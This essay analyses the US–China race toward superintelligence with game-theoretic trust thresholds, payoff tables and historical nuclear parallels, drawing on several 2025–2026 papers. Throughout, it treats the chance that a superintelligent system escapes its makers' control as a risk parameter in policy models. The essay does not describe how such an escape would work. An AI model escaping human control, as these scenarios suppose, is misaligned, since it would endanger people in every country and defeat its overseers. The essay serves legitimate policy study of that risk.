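If an American project could eventually disarm China, Beijing would have a strong reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeded. Washington would be safe from such an attack if Beijing did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then Beijing would not be racing. Secrecy might help, but the data centres would be hard to hide. Beijing might also choose not to attack because it thought it could win the race, but then the American lead would be too small to allow time for safety work.

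A state could pull decisively ahead only if its AI systems improved very suddenly, because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. But sudden improvement would also leave the least time to learn how to control those systems, making loss of control more likely. Even systems that obeyed their owners would give a few people overwhelming power at home, so an American victory could destroy the democracy that its supporters wanted to protect.

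Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list three similar dangers: a rival may overtake, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control. They are less sure about the war, because they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over data centres that look harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a government might take a similar risk if it could see its rival's systems rapidly improving themselves.

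Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, whereas in a trust dilemma it would rather that neither raced, and it races only if it expects its rival to. Kydd's trustworthy state already has these preferences, and the dangers give other states a reason to have them too.

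### How far the threshold falls

In an earlier example, companies' warnings cut a trustworthy state's payoff for exploiting its rival from 3 to 2. A government more worried about losing control might put that payoff at 1, and the trust threshold then falls from 0.67 to 0.40. If mutual racing is also worth 1 instead of 2, the threshold falls to 0.25. A state that saw a 0.3 chance that its rival was trustworthy could then hold back without waiting for a costly signal, provided that a trustworthy rival would hold back too.

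An untrustworthy state's payoff for exploitation would also fall, from 4 to 2, below the 3 that it gets from mutual cooperation. It would therefore want a halt, though it would be no friendlier, and would join one if it thought its rival at least 50 per cent likely to do the same.

However, a system that escaped its makers' control would also endanger other countries. If the state that held back also suffered from its rival's accident, so that its payoff from being exploited was −1 instead of 0, the threshold would rise from 0.25 back to 0.40. The danger of an accident therefore makes restraint more attractive only to the extent that restraint reduces that danger.

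In Katzke and Futerman's examples, the best choice depends heavily on the payoffs. Their payoff table gives each state 10 if neither races and 1 if both do, and their description of the game fits the table only if a lone racer gets 2 and the other state 0. In another example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and is 90 per cent confident of controlling it. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It cares only about survival and counts Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. On these assumptions, the United States has a 90 per cent chance of survival if it builds superintelligence and an 80 per cent chance if it does not.

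| Case | Both hold back (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Rival races alone (S) | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier payoffs | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Winning alone is dangerous | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mutual racing is worse too | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Katzke and Futerman's table | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Their survival example | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |

In the example, the United States builds superintelligence because a 10 per cent chance of disaster is better than a 20 per cent chance. It would hold back only if it were 90 per cent sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman use the example to show how a rational state could race despite a danger to humanity, though they think the combined dangers of a race make their table the better guide. But the table assumes its conclusion, because giving a state 10 for mutual restraint and 2 for winning already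 treats winning as hardly worth having.

A small extension of the example shows how much danger it would take. Suppose that two such states are evenly matched, and let h be the chance that the winner loses control. The threshold is then

(1−h) / (1+h)

When the danger, h, is 0.1, each state must be 82 per cent sure that it can trust the other. This threshold falls to 67 per cent at h = 0.2 and 33 per cent at h = 0.5. As long as a government considers defeat as bad as extinction, the threshold falls slowly as the danger rises.

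### What a moratorium would require

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the assumption that defeat and extinction are equally bad. Theirs is the model behind the races called Trust and Subversion, which a newspaper article applied to Amodei's essay. Each of two states either pauses or races. Racing makes a state faster but carries a 15 per cent risk that its system will escape control if it wins. A safe victory is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1−W, where W is the winner's advantage. An escape costs both states C. If its rival is pausing, a state prefers to pause too when

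C ≥ (W/h) × (1 − e^(−h/σ)) × L − 1

Here h is the 15 per cent risk, L is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is large, the speed that a state gains by racing does less to decide who wins. For two evenly matched states the formulas give these costs:

| Assumptions | C at which a state pauses if its rival does | C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
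|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues call the range below the first figure Preemption, where both states race. Trust lies between the two figures, where either a race or a pause can last. Safe Harmony lies above the second, where trust is unnecessary. To be outside Preemption in the top row, a state must consider an escape at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Katzke and Futerman's survival-minded state considers an escape no worse than defeat. In a winner-takes-all race that makes C zero, so the state falls well inside Preemption.

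A lead makes agreement harder. If the leader would win an equal contest 73 per cent of the time, it is willing to join a pause once C reaches 0.4, but the laggard is willing only once C reaches 2.8. If the leader's chance is 88 per cent, at any C between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to overtake it, which is Subversion. American chip controls that widened the lead would therefore make Washington more willing to pause and Beijing less willing.

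The model had not been peer reviewed when it appeared in May 2026. Some of its assumptions favour a pause, namely that a pause removes all of the danger and that somebody still wins the contest safely. A real moratorium might end with the control problem unsolved. The 15 per cent risk is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, and if the true risk were 5 per cent, the 1.6 in the table would become 2.9. Roussel and colleagues also give both states the same value of C, and acknowledge that differing beliefs about it would affect the result.

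In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the RAND Corporation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model countries that accelerate when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. Both may end up worse off than if they had slowed down together. When the risk is larger than the benefit, cooperation becomes more stable, although countries may still accelerate. This is close to what Roussel and colleagues found, although the paper's title suggests the opposite conclusion, and the two papers disagree mostly about which payoffs are realistic. But Abraham and colleagues assume that one country will certainly build the technology, so the countries in their model can slow down but cannot stop.

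*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, gives a simpler test. Building alone stops being attractive once the chance of catastrophe exceeds V / (V + H), where V is the value of winning and H is the harm of catastrophe. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival.

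That is correct about which game the states are playing, but the harm of losing affects how much they must trust each other. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 20 per cent chance. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the trust threshold is 0.44. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.71. Both cases are trust dilemmas, but a wary government would race in the second.

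### Whether each government believes the other is afraid

A government that fears a superintelligence would escape control may still race if it is unsure that its rival shares the fear. Suppose Washington has this fear, so it would halt if it put the chance of Chinese restraint at 0.25 or more, and it puts the chance that Beijing is trustworthy at 0.3. A trustworthy Beijing without the fear would still have a threshold of 0.67 and would race out of mistrust. If Washington thinks Beijing is as likely to share its fear as not, it should put the chance of Chinese restraint at only 0.15, so it would race too. To halt, it would need to be 83 per cent sure that Beijing was afraid, and Beijing would need similar confidence about Washington.

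Those figures assume that a hostile Beijing always races. If Washington expected every frightened government to hold back, whether friendly or hostile, it would put the chance of restraint at 0.5, which is enough for a friendly state to hold back and just enough for a hostile one. The same fears can therefore lead to a race or a halt, so Abraham and colleagues want cooperation to rest on common knowledge of the risks, where each government knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

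Beijing has said more than Washington about losing control of AI, and its regulators have done more about it. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that China's cyberspace regulator recently called for safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. The government also sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. But in its latest five-year plan, the government also tells the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes.

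Trump, who in September called fear of AI a hoax, told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Frudd quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main federal testing centre at $15 million, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. Some in Congress want to go much further, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative who has called for a ban on superintelligence.

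None of this amounts to common knowledge. Washington also has reason to doubt Chinese warnings, because slowing the leader would help China even if Beijing were not afraid. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing is frightened, and that a frightened Beijing would call for human control 90 per cent of the time and an unafraid one 70 per cent. The call should raise Washington's estimate only to 56 per cent. Suppose instead that Beijing ordered its laboratories not to release their best models, which a frightened government might do 40 per cent of the time and an unafraid one 5 per cent. The estimate should then rise to 89 per cent, above the 83 per cent in the example. But a laboratory can keep building a model it is not allowed to release.

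### Why a frightened government might still race

Leaders may expect to keep control, as the American government does in Katzke and Futerman's example. Rendall and colleagues think many will dismiss the danger as science fiction, because nobody has yet seen a superintelligent system. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too. The comparison answers the claim that the danger is impossible, but a leader who has to justify giving up an industry's profits also needs some idea of how likely the danger is.

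Some people see the danger itself as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to gain time for safety work. Bessent similarly said in November that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The plan requires that Beijing neither steal nor attack the technology, and that Washington use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do so. If leaders nevertheless believe in the plan, their payoff for racing alone stays near 3, and the threshold stays near 0.67.

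A lead in AI is also useful for making money, hacking and fighting, even if no one ever builds superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept this and would leave ordinary competition alone, banning only projects to build superintelligence, which they think an outsider could easily tell apart from civilian AI. They think a general ban on AI is unlikely to succeed, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. The narrower ban depends on companies keeping the two kinds of work separate, which companies do not seem to do. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba sells computing services to other businesses, and would presumably develop superintelligence through those products.

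Rendall and colleagues think that China is not yet racing, since its leaders neither talk nor act in public as though they were trying to reach superintelligence first. They blame the story of a race mainly on Americans, including technology companies that stand to gain from it. A government that was racing might hide it, so public behaviour is limited evidence. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, American talk of winning could push Beijing into the race that Washington fears, as in a security dilemma.

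### What fear of nuclear war did

Fear of a shared catastrophe also restrained Washington and Moscow, but far more in using nuclear weapons than in producing them. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats production and use as different games. A state gains an advantage if it builds a bomb and its rival does not, so both build. A state that fires first suffers retaliation and ends up worse off than if neither had fired. With the post's illustrative payoffs for firing, each side should refrain if it is at least one-third sure that the other will refrain. By the mid-1980s the superpowers had more than 60,000 warheads between them, and neither had fired one at the other.

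Superintelligence might endanger its maker as soon as it worked, unlike a Soviet warhead, which did little harm to Moscow while it sat in its silo. During the Second World War, American physicists briefly worried about a similar danger, that the first atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. The physicists went ahead after calculating that the atmosphere would not ignite, but no one can yet do such a calculation for superintelligence.

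Radioactive fallout is a closer parallel, because a government that tested bombs in the open air also contaminated its own citizens' milk. In 1963 this shared danger led the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could detect such tests from outside the others' territory. They could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need, so the superpowers moved their tests underground and continued the arms race.

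Fear was not enough to stop the bomb either. In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the American Baruch Plan proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. Washington wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, and Moscow wanted them destroyed first. Both governments knew what the weapon could do, but neither would take the first risk. Opponents of a superintelligence race have the advantage that neither country has superintelligence yet, but they also have no Hiroshima to show that it is dangerous. Katzke and Futerman expect governments that understand the danger to need little enforcement, but the failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that this view underestimates how much the order of the steps matters.

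Some US–Soviet cooperation needed very little trust. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods of controlling AI for the same reason, and think it would signal a wish to avoid a race. The signal would be weak, since a hostile state would also want its rival's systems under control. Sharing would still make both countries safer, as long as the methods did not also make the rival's models more capable.
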